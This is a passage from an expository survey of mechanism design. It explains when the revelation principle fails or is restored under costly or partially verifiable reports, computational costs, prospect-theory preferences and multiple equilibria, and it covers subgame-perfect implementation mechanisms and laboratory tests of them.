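They also prove a new revelation principle for markets with at least two designers and two agents. Each designer sends private signals to the agents and then asks every agent for an *extended type*, which consists of the agent's own type and the signals received from the other designers. In equilibrium, the agents report their extended types truthfully and the designers do not randomise over mechanisms. Adding more rounds of signals and reports produces no further outcomes. If there is only one agent, private disclosures have no role, but designers can support some outcomes only by revealing their menus gradually.

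## Reports that are costly or impossible for some types

The simulation proof assumes that every type can send every report at no cost. This assumption often fails when reports include evidence. A person without a degree has no genuine diploma to show, and a seller may have to spend money to make poor goods look better. A designer may then get the outcomes she wants only if some people lie.

### Fruit that looks better than it is

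This example is adapted from *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart 2017). Ann wants to sell a crate of fruit to Bob, a grocer, who designs the mechanism. She knows whether the fruit is rotten, decent or fresh, but Bob sees only how it looks. Ann can always make the fruit look worse. With dye, she can also make it look one grade better, so rotten fruit can pass as decent but not as fresh. Bob wants to accept the crate unless the fruit is rotten, but Ann wants to sell it either way.

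If Ann is to be honest about decent fruit, Bob has to accept fruit that looks decent. But then she will dye rotten fruit to look decent and sell it to him. He does better to accept only fruit that looks fresh. Ann then dyes decent fruit to look fresh, but she cannot make rotten fruit look fresh. Bob therefore buys the decent fruit and not the rotten, exactly as he wanted, but only because Ann lies about the decent fruit.

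The classical proof fails at the step that assumes Ann could have chosen the other type's plan. In Bob's mechanism, Ann makes decent fruit look fresh, so the conversion attaches the result of doing so to the report "decent". She could not have made rotten fruit look fresh, but she can report "decent" when her fruit is rotten. The conversion therefore gives her a deviation she did not have before.

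Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, discovered the problem with a similar chain of three types. Let $M(\theta)$ be the set of reports that type $\theta$ can send, which always includes $\theta$ itself. Their *nested range condition* requires that

$$\theta' \in M(\theta) \ \Rightarrow\ M(\theta') \subseteq M(\theta).$$

The condition is that anyone who can claim to be $\theta'$ can also send every report that $\theta'$ can send. The proof then works again. If Ann can claim to be $\theta'$ in the direct mechanism, she could also have sent whatever $\theta'$ sent in the original mechanism, and she would not have gained by doing so. If the condition fails, some type can claim to be $\theta'$ but cannot send a report $x$ that $\theta'$ can send. A designer who accepts only $x$ then recreates the fruit example.

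The condition holds for customers who can pretend to have arrived later than they did, but not earlier. It fails for people who can exaggerate their income by at most 10%, since two 10% exaggerations in a row would exceed the limit.

Without the condition, the designer has to work out who should lie and how. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding an optimal mechanism is then NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences, as in the fruit example. Zhang and Sandholm impose the nested range condition at every information set, which lets their efficient algorithm for mediated games also handle messages that only some players can send.

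### One test at a time

So far, the look of the fruit has been Ann's only report. Suppose Bob also lets her say what is in the crate, and accepts the fruit if she calls it decent and it looks fresh. She still dyes decent fruit, but she can now describe it honestly.

This works because each type has *maximal evidence*, which is available only to types who could also show everything else she has. For decent fruit, this is the fresh look. Bull and Watson (2007) call an evidence structure with this property *normal*. In normal structures, it is enough to have one round in which everyone states her type and presents her maximal evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023) point out in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* that the nested range condition is stricter, because it requires the honest report itself to be the maximal evidence.

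Normality can fail when people cannot present all their evidence. Suppose an employer wants to hire only applicants who speak both French and German, but the interviewer has time to test only one. If applicants choose the language when they state their skills, someone who speaks only French can claim to speak both and choose French. The interviewer cannot distinguish her from an applicant who really speaks both.

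The employer can solve this problem in three stages. The applicant first says which languages she speaks. If she claims both, the employer tosses a coin to choose one, tells her the result, and then tests her in that language. An applicant who speaks only French would fail half the time if she claimed both. She gains nothing by lying if failing is at least as bad for her as getting the job is good, for example because she forfeits a deposit. The coin toss has to come after her report, because if she heard the result first, she would claim both languages whenever it came up French.

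Bull and Watson show that, even without normality, it is enough for the agents to make claims, the designer to reply, and the agents then to present evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz explain that the reply is unnecessary if there is only one agent and the designer does not randomise. The agent can then predict the designer's request from her own claim, so she can present the evidence immediately. If there were time to test both languages, the two results together would be maximal evidence, and one round would again be enough.

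### Evidence as part of the outcome

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, argues that the revelation principle never really failed. In his view, the mistake was to describe an outcome as "Bob accepts the crate" when it should be "Bob accepts the crate and the fruit looks fresh". Let $E(\theta)$ be the evidence available to type $\theta$. Strausz extends the utility function to pairs of an outcome $x$ and evidence $e$:

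$$U(x, e \mid \theta) = \begin{cases} u(x, \theta) & \text{if } e \in E(\theta) \\ u(x, \theta) - C & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is so large that nobody would ever choose evidence she lacks. In a direct mechanism, Ann now makes a claim about her type, and the mechanism determines both the outcome and the evidence she must present. If she says "decent", Bob accepts the crate and she has to make the fruit look fresh. With rotten fruit this would cost her $C$, so she doesn't say it.

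The classical proof then applies without changes, because imitating another type still requires that type's evidence. If $e(\theta')$ is the evidence that the mechanism demands from type $\theta'$, honesty is optimal exactly when

$$e(\theta') \in E(\theta) \ \Rightarrow\ u(f(\theta), \theta) \ge u(f(\theta'), \theta) \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

This assumes that the designer can bind agents to present particular evidence. In a later paper that replaces Strausz's, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz treat presenting evidence as an action, like those in Myerson's work on mediators. If the designer cannot control this action, agents must be obedient as well as honest, and she may be able to implement fewer outcomes.

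Suppose a firm wants to send its engineers to Oslo and its accountants to Rome, but the engineers prefer Rome and the accountants prefer Oslo. Each employee has a diploma in her field, which she can withhold. If the firm cannot require employees to show their diplomas, it has to choose a city for those who show nothing, and everyone who prefers that city will show nothing. If it can, it offers one contract for Oslo that requires an engineering diploma and another for Rome that requires an accounting diploma. Each employee can fulfil only the contract for the city where the firm wants to send her.

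The difference disappears if the firm can punish silence with something that everyone dislikes, such as a large fine. It also disappears if, among the types who have any given piece of evidence, there is one who can prove only things that all the others can prove too. The designer can then treat whoever presents that evidence as this type.

Kephart concedes that honesty returns in this sense but doubts that it helps the designer much. The designer still has to find the right evidence to demand from each type, which is the hard part. The classical principle is useful because she knows in advance what everyone will report. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz's theorem establishes only that suitable evidence exists if the rule is implementable. Normality makes the search unnecessary, because she can always ask for maximal evidence. Randomisation also makes it unnecessary if she controls the evidence,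 because she can then make a claim unattractive to everyone who lacks any piece of the evidence that should go with it, as in the language test.

### Lies that cost money

Many lies are possible but costly. In Kephart's original example, making rotten fruit look fresh costs Ann 30, making rotten fruit look decent or decent fruit look fresh costs her 10, and a sale is worth 20 to her. If Bob accepts fruit that looks decent, Ann gains 10 by making rotten fruit look decent. If he accepts only fruit that looks fresh, she gains 10 by making decent fruit look fresh but would lose 10 by doing the same with rotten fruit. Without payments, Bob again needs her to lie about decent fruit if he is to accept it and reject rotten fruit.

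If Bob can adjust the price, he can get honest reports by paying 10 less for fruit that looks decent. Ann then gains nothing by dyeing rotten fruit, and she does as well selling decent fruit honestly as dyeing it.

But price changes do not always work. Suppose nobody else would buy rotten fruit, so selling it to Bob is worth 35 to Ann, while selling him decent fruit is worth 20. To keep her from passing off rotten fruit as decent, Bob has to make the sale at least 25 less attractive to her than admitting that the fruit is rotten. But then she would rather make decent fruit look rotten than sell it honestly. If he instead accepts only fruit that looks fresh and pays 8 less for it, she gains 2 by dyeing decent fruit and would lose 3 by dyeing rotten fruit.

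To see what goes wrong in general, let $c(a, x)$ be the cost to type $a$ of sending report $x$, where honest reports are free. Suppose type $b$ sends $x$ in the original mechanism, and the designer wants $b$ to report honestly instead. This saves $b$ a cost of $c(b, x)$, which the designer can take from her through the payments. Type $a$ used to need $c(a, x)$ to get $b$'s outcome. She now needs $c(a, b)$ for the lie and loses $c(b, x)$ in payments. The conversion does not make lying more attractive if

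$$c(a, x) \ \le\ c(a, b) + c(b, x).$$

This is the triangle inequality, and it fails in the fruit example because 30 is more than 10 + 10. It would hold if Ann could dye rotten fruit to look decent and then treat it like decent fruit, but the dyed fruit is still rotten.

Kephart, whose results Kephart and Conitzer (2021) later published under the same title, determines exactly when the designer can restrict attention to truthful mechanisms, whatever the outcomes and preferences are. The conditions must hold for all types $a \ne b$ and all reports $x$:

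| Compared with the original mechanism, the designer may change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Payments but not utilities | The triangle inequality |
| Payments and utilities | The triangle inequality, unless no chain of possible lies leads from $b$ to $a$ |
| Utilities but not payments | $c(a, x) \le c(a, b)$ whenever $b$ can send $x$ |
| Neither | Every lie is free or impossible, and the nested range condition holds |

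The exception in the second row would apply if Ann could not make good fruit look worse. Bob could then pay her to admit that fruit is rotten without tempting her to call decent fruit rotten too. The third row's condition is hard to meet because the designer cannot take back what $b$ saves by being honest, so the lie has to be costly enough.

Dishonest mechanisms can be wasteful, as when Ann spends 10 on dye that does not improve the fruit, but the waste need not be large. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) cites work by Deneckere and Severinov in which agents send several costly signals. Using several signals greatly expands what a designer can implement, and the results are nearly efficient when lying costs little.

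### Agents who pay for thinking

Even when anyone can say anything for free, working out what to say may take effort. In Halpern and Pass (2014), *Algorithmic Rationality*, each player chooses a computer program to play for her. Her utility depends on what the programs do and on how complex they are, for example how long they run. Halpern and Pass note that the revelation principle fails in this setting.

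Suppose a puzzle takes a trained applicant one hour and an untrained one ten hours, and a job is worth five hours of effort to either of them. An employer who hires whoever solves the puzzle gets only trained applicants. In the direct mechanism, the employer asks applicants whether they are trained and solves the puzzle for those who say yes, so everyone says yes. The simulation proof assumes that the designer can take over an agent's work without affecting incentives, but here the work kept untrained applicants away.

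A direct mechanism can also create extra work for the agents. If Ann's type is a number with a thousand digits and the outcome depends only on the last one, she can save effort by reading only that digit and making up the others. The outcome is the same as if she had been honest, so the two reports would be equally good under the classical proof.

Halpern and Pass treat the principle's failure as a reason to rethink basic concepts, including equilibrium itself, rather than trying to repair the principle. For example, rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium if random choices cost more than fixed ones. Against an opponent who chooses at random, any fixed move does equally well and costs less, but a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat. Costs can also help a designer. If she publishes a program that plays the intended strategy, and writing another one takes effort, people will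 not deviate for a small gain.

### Agents who care when the coin lands

Under cumulative prospect theory, lies are free and thinking is easy, but people do not value a mixture of two lotteries at the average of their separate values. An expected-utility maximiser does. If $V$ is her value for a lottery, and she gets lottery $K$ with probability $p$ and lottery $L$ otherwise, then

$$V(pK + (1-p)L) = p\,V(K) + (1-p)\,V(L).$$

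The simulation proof needs this equation when an agent chooses her action at random. Suppose Ann can take \$3, a lottery ticket that pays \$5 with probability 0.8, or a book. She treats a probability of 0.8 as 0.6, so the ticket is also worth \$3 to her. The book is worth \$2.90 to her if she has type 1 and \$4 if she has type 2. In one equilibrium, therefore, type 1 tosses a coin to choose between the money and the ticket, and type 2 takes the book.

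In the direct mechanism, Ann reports her type and the designer tosses the coin for her. If she reports type 1, she has a 90% chance of getting at least \$3 and a 40% chance of getting another \$2 on top. If she treats 0.9 as 0.71 and 0.4 as 0.37, this is worth

$$3 \cdot 0.71 + 2 \cdot 0.37 = 2.87$$

to her, which is less than the book. She therefore claims to have type 2. No truthful direct mechanism can give type 1 the same lottery and type 2 the book, although the original mechanism did.

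*Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* solves this problem by having a mediator send messages before agents report. The designer tosses the coin first and privately tells Ann the result. Ann then reports her type, and if she reports type 1, she gets the money after heads and the ticket after tails. Either is worth \$3 to her once she knows which one she would get, so she reports honestly after both messages. In general, the designer draws a private message for each agent, and the outcome can depend on both messages and reports. For Bayesian Nash equilibrium, the designer can then restrict attention to mechanisms in which agents report truthfully whatever message they receive.

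A dominant strategy, which is best against every combination of the others' plans, may not be best for an agent who is unsure which combination she faces, because she again evaluates a mixture. The paper therefore distinguishes dominant strategies from *belief-dominant* ones, which are best under every belief about what the others will do. The two are the same for agents who maximise expected utility.

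## When other equilibria matter

The classical proof starts from one equilibrium and reproduces its outcome, but honesty may be one of several equilibria in the new mechanism. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol choose between $a$ and $b$ by majority, and each reports a favourite. Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is all three reporting $a$ whatever they prefer, because no single vote can then change the result.

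So far, we have said that a mechanism implements a social choice function if at least one of its equilibria yields the prescribed outcomes. A mechanism *fully implements* the function if it has an equilibrium and every equilibrium yields those outcomes.

In *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Moore and Repullo (1988) doubt that agents will settle on honesty just because it is the obvious thing to do, since the agents may all prefer another equilibrium. If a manager's incentive scheme has one equilibrium in which the team works hard and another in which everyone lies and shirks, the team will probably shirk.

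### What the designer has to assume

Each mechanism gives the designer a set of possible payoffs, one for each equilibrium. Suppose she summarizes this set with a single number that lies between the worst and best payoffs and changes continuously with the set. Whitmeyer considers simultaneous mechanisms in which the designer knows the prior, the probability of each type profile. In this setting, truthful direct mechanisms are as good for her as any others in every environment only if her number is always the best payoff.

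The proof uses examples like this one. Ann and Bob each have type 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. They report their types, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Ann and Bob each get a payoff of 0 if both are honest or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. The designer gets $b$ if both are honest, a lower payoff $a$ if both lie, and $(3a-b)/2$ if only one lies.

Ann and Bob want to do the same as each other, so it is an equilibrium for both to be honest and another for both to lie. In every other equilibrium, each lies half the time on average, and the designer expects

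$$\tfrac14 b + \tfrac14 a + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{3a-b}{2} = a.$$

If $b = 10$ and $a = 6$, she gets 10 from honesty and 6 from any other equilibrium.

Now suppose each agent can also send a third message, $C$, which then becomes part of the outcome. An agent's payoffs are:

| | Other is honest | Other lies | Other sends $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Lie** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
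| **$C$** | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Sending $C$ is always better than lying, so nobody lies. Once nobody lies, honesty is always better than $C$. Honesty is therefore the only equilibrium, and the designer gets 10. Like the free pass in the earlier three-period example, $C$ is a message that nobody sends in equilibrium, but it works by making lies unattractive rather than by changing anyone's beliefs.

No direct mechanism can do this. The designer gets 10 for certain only if the outcome always identifies both true types, so different types must send different reports. An agent with two types has only two reports, so none is left for $C$. The mechanism must therefore be the original one, perhaps with the labels swapped, and it still has the bad equilibria. Accepting slightly less than 10 does not help, because any direct mechanism with an equilibrium payoff close to 10 also has another equilibrium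 with a payoff close to 6.

A designer who averages the best and worst payoffs values the direct mechanism at 8 and the one with $C$ at 10. Only a designer who counts on the best equilibrium is indifferent between them. Whitmeyer extends the example to any finite set of payoffs and shows that the theorem holds even if values are private and types are independent.

### When the designer does not know the prior

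If the agents know the prior but the designer knows only that it belongs to some set, honesty may be optimal under one prior and not under another. Direct mechanisms always suffice only if each type's beliefs about the other agents are the same under every prior in the set.

If at least two agents have more than one type, this means she must know the prior after all. Let $p$ and $q$ be two priors in the set. If they give each type of Ann the same beliefs about Bob, the ratio $p(\theta)/q(\theta)$ can depend only on Ann's type. Likewise, if they give each type of Bob the same beliefs about Ann, the ratio can depend only on Bob's type. The ratio is therefore constant, and since probabilities add up to 1, $p = q$.

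Even if only one agent has private information, the designer must also judge each mechanism by the most favourable prior. Suppose Bob has type 0 or 1 and always prefers decision 0. Ann has only one possible type, but she knows whether the probability that Bob has type 0 is 80% or 20%. Ann and the designer each get 1 if the decision matches Bob's type and 0 otherwise. If Ann decides, she picks the more likely type, and the designer's expected payoff is 0.8 under either prior. In a direct mechanism, Ann has nothing to report, and Bob is honest only if his report does not affect the decision. A direct mechanism that gives the designer an expected payoff of 0.8 under one prior therefore gives her only 0.2 under the other.

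This result depends on what counts as a type. Whitmeyer shows that if agents report the prior along with their types, the designer again needs to be optimistic only about the equilibrium.

### Removing bad equilibria with a bet

A designer who can use payments does not always need this optimism. Suppose values are private, types are independent, utility is additive in money, and the designer can choose any payments. Whitmeyer proves that for any equilibrium of any mechanism in which people take part voluntarily, some direct mechanism gives the designer almost the same expected profit and has honest reporting as its only equilibrium.

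The designer first adjusts the payments slightly, so that honesty is strictly better than lying when the others are honest. She then adds a bet. For example, if Ann and Bob are each equally likely to have type 0 or 1, the bet can require Bob to pay Ann a large sum $K$ when their reports match, and Ann to pay Bob $K$ when they differ. If Bob is honest, he reports 0 and 1 equally often, so Ann expects to break even whatever she reports, and the bet gives her no reason to lie.

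But if Bob reports 1 more than half the time, Ann gains by reporting 1 too, and Bob then wants to report 0. So when $K$ is large, in any equilibrium both must send each report about half the time. With private values and independent types, Ann cares how often Bob sends each report, but not whether his reports are true. Apart from the bet, both then do strictly better by reporting honestly.

Suppose one of them still lies. Either could switch to honesty and break even on the bet. Their current expected winnings add up to zero, so if one would lose on the bet by switching, the other would gain the same amount by switching instead. Apart from the bet, switching helps whoever is lying and harms nobody. At least one therefore gains overall by switching, so this is not an equilibrium.

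The stakes may have to be very high, which would be a problem for agents who dislike risk or have little money.

### Challenging a lie

In a game tree, the designer can remove unwanted equilibria by letting one agent challenge another's report. Suppose Ann has agreed to sell Bob a good that will be worth 14 to him if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both will know the quality, but a court will not, so their contract cannot depend on it directly. They want Bob to pay what the good is worth to him.

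A buyer and seller who both know the quality could each announce it, trade at the corresponding price if their announcements match, and pay large fines if they don't. Honesty is then an equilibrium, but so is any lie they both tell. When the agents know everything, honesty can be made an equilibrium for almost any social choice function, so Moore and Repullo write that the revelation principle here has "almost no cutting power".

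They propose mechanisms with several stages instead. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, illustrate the idea with an example from Hart and Moore:

1. Bob announces the quality. If he says "high", he buys the good for 14 and the game ends.
2. If he says "low", Ann can accept this and sell him the good for 10, or challenge him.
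3. If she challenges, Bob pays a fine of 9 to a third party and can then buy the good for 6. If he buys it, Ann receives the 6 and also his fine. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 too, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

Suppose the quality is high and Bob says "low". If Ann challenges, he pays the fine whatever he does next. Buying gives him 14 − 6 = 8, while refusing gives him an even chance of a good worth 14, or 7 on average, so he buys. Ann gets 15 instead of 10, so she challenges. Bob ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while honesty would have given him 0.

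If the quality is low, Bob would refuse the second offer, because buying would give him 4 and the coin toss would give him 5. A challenge would cost Ann 9 for an even chance of keeping the good, so she accepts his announcement. Therefore, in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, where every move is optimal when it is made, Bob announces the quality honestly.

Moore and Repullo show that three stages are enough to implement almost any social choice function in this way if there are at least three agents and a divisible private good such as money. With two agents, the designer must also be able to destroy or give away enough of that good. Their general mechanisms are more complicated than this one and have simultaneous moves at some stages. If several outcomes are acceptable, the agents also have to coordinate on which one to announce. *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing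 on an Infinite Menu* (2025) avoids this problem in a risk-sharing setting by letting the last mover choose from posted prices.

### Why honest reports cannot replace the challenge

Suppose a simultaneous mechanism has a Nash equilibrium in which Bob buys the low-quality good for 10. He prefers this to anything he could get by deviating. If the quality is high instead, he values the good more, so buying it for 10 is at least as attractive relative to the alternatives. Ann cares only about money, so her preferences don't change. The same plans are therefore still an equilibrium, and Bob can get a high-quality good for 10. No simultaneous mechanism can rule this out, whatever messages it allows.

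Maskin's general condition, *Maskin monotonicity*, requires a rule to keep choosing the same outcome when the state changes, unless some agent now prefers an alternative to that outcome that she did not prefer before. Every rule that a simultaneous mechanism fully implements in Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, which excludes many rules that involve payments. In an example by Moore and Repullo, a town builds a bridge whichever of two states occurs. One household values the bridge at 1 in the first state and 100 in the second, but monotonicity forbids charging that household more in the second.

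Converting the buyer–seller tree into a gradual revelation mechanism does not work either. An honest Bob who has said "low" would refuse the second offer, so pruning removes the option to buy, because only a liar would use it. Without that option, Ann has no reason to challenge a lie, since Bob would have to refuse and she would have to pay the fine.

### What a report reveals later

When agents have private information about their own preferences, no one else can be certain whether a report is a lie. Bergin and Sen, in *Extensive Form Implementation in Incomplete Information Environments*, show that an extensive-form mechanism can still help rule out unwanted equilibria, because the same report leads to different beliefs depending on whether agents report honestly.

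In the vote between $a$ and $b$, suppose the three voters' preferences are independent. For some priors, no simultaneous mechanism fully implements majority rule in Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Bergin and Sen add a second stage. When the voters report, Ann can also ask for a check. If she does and the reports are unanimous, Bob then chooses the outcome. Otherwise the majority wins.

If everyone is honest, the check changes nothing, because after three reports of $a$, Bob prefers $a$ and chooses it. But if everyone reports $a$ regardless of their preferences, Bob may prefer $b$. When Ann prefers $b$, she gains by asking for a check, so everyone always reporting $a$ is no longer an equilibrium. It is also not an equilibrium for Ann to ask for checks while everyone keeps reporting $a$. If Carol prefers $a$, she can then report $b$ to break the unanimity, and $a$ wins by two votes to one.

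The check works here because Bob's report means something different when he is not honest. In another example, it works because Bob changes his behaviour. Carol reports her type, and if Ann challenges the report, Bob chooses between two outcomes. If he trusts the report, he picks the one that is bad for Ann. If he thinks Carol would have made the same report whatever her type, he relies on the prior and picks the one Ann wants. Ann therefore challenges only when Carol's report is uninformative.

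The general condition, *posterior reversal*, concerns patterns of lies that change the outcome. For each one, some agent's report must lead to different beliefs than it would under honesty, and a mechanism must be able to use this difference to reward a challenger. With at least three agents and enough conflict of interest, an incentive-compatible social choice function can be fully implemented in sequential equilibrium if it meets this condition for every such pattern that simultaneous mechanisms cannot remove. The theorem considers only equilibria in which agents do not randomise. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) still lists full implementation by finite or direct mechanisms under incomplete information among the main open problems.

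### Small doubts about the quality

The buyer–seller mechanism relies on Ann and Bob both knowing the quality and knowing that the other knows it. Aghion and colleagues replace this knowledge with private signals that are almost always right. Suppose the two qualities are equally likely and both signals are correct in 98.99% of cases. When Bob's signal is low and Ann's is high, the quality is 200 times as likely to be low as high.

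If Bob were always honest, Ann would conclude from a report of "low" that her own high signal was wrong, and she would not challenge him. But then Bob could also say "low" after a high signal and pay 10 for a good that is almost certainly worth 14. So honesty is not an equilibrium, however small the doubts. There are also no equilibria that approach the intended play as the doubts vanish, where Bob is honest and Ann challenges "low" only after a high signal.

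With slightly different signals, the mechanism also has a sequential equilibrium in which Bob always says "low" and Ann never challenges. If she unexpectedly did, sequential equilibrium would allow him to believe that she makes this mistake mostly after a low signal. He would then conclude that the quality is low and refuse the second offer, so she is right not to challenge. When both know the quality for certain, a challenge cannot change his mind about it.

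Other mechanisms have the same problem. Aghion and colleagues prove that whenever a finite tree with public moves fully implements a rule that is not Maskin monotonic in subgame perfect equilibrium, some arbitrarily small doubts create a sequential equilibrium with a wrong outcome. By Maskin's argument, the right equilibrium for one state is still a Nash equilibrium in another state where its outcome is wrong. Subgame perfection excludes it there because it relies on a threat that nobody would carry out. With the doubts, players can hold beliefs that make the threat credible.

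In Moore and Repullo's mechanisms with money, honesty in pure strategies can remain an equilibrium under all small doubts only if the rule is strategy-proof. In that case, honesty is already a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism, although that mechanism may have other equilibria.

### Players who know what they want

In the bad equilibrium, a challenge changes Bob's mind about what the good is worth to him. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, instead consider people who know their own preferences and are only slightly unsure about those of others. They show that two-stage mechanisms, in which one player moves after the other, still work under this slight uncertainty, while longer ones often do not.

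For example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and the worker accepts or declines. A worker with a good outside option declines the low wage, so the firm offers him the high one and offers other workers the low one. This rule is not Maskin monotonic, since every worker prefers the high wage. But as long as workers know their outside options, a firm that is slightly unsure about them will still almost always make the right offer. An equilibrium in which the firm makes the wrong offer requires a worker to infer from a low offer that his outside option is better than he thought.

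This reply does not resolve the problem with the three-stage buyer–seller mechanism. If Bob knows exactly what the good is worth to him, Ann has even more reason to trust his announcement over her own signal, and he can exploit that trust.

### Challenges in the laboratory

Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested a similar mechanism in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, and the mechanism was meant to make him pay half its value. The seller could challenge either announcement, and the fine was 25.

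When both sides knew the value, sellers challenged more than 90% of lies and less than 5% of honest announcements. Yet buyers with a good worth 70 lied more than 30% of the time. An honest buyer gained 35 if the seller accepted his announcement and lost 25 if she challenged it. A liar gained 60 if she accepted and 20 if she challenged. If sellers challenge 90% of lies, a liar earns 24 on average, so a buyer should expect to earn more by being honest unless he thinks the chance of an honest announcement being challenged is above 18%. Many buyers overestimated this chance. Even most of the honest buyers believed that lying would have earned them more, so they were apparently honest for its own sake.

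In other sessions, participants received signals that were correct 90% or 95% of the time. Lies after a high signal became 15 to 25 percentage points more common and did not decline with experience. Signals that were correct 99% of the time led to as many lies as those that were correct 95% of the time. In a simpler mechanism, sellers could not challenge the announcement "high". This greatly reduced lying when both sides knew the value, but lies remained common when they were unsure of it.

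Fines can also cause resentment. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, found that large fines led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. They designed a mechanism that accounts for such retaliation, and most participants told the truth in it.

*Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) proposes two-stage mechanisms with simultaneous reports. When the agents know the state, these mechanisms fully implement any social choice function, assuming only that at the start of the game the agents are rational and expect each other to be. The mechanisms also withstand small doubts about the state, though presumably not every kind of doubt that the 2012 theorem allows. In experiments, they produced more honesty and more efficient outcomes than several earlier proposals, with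 and without such doubts, and participants were willing to use them when given the choice.
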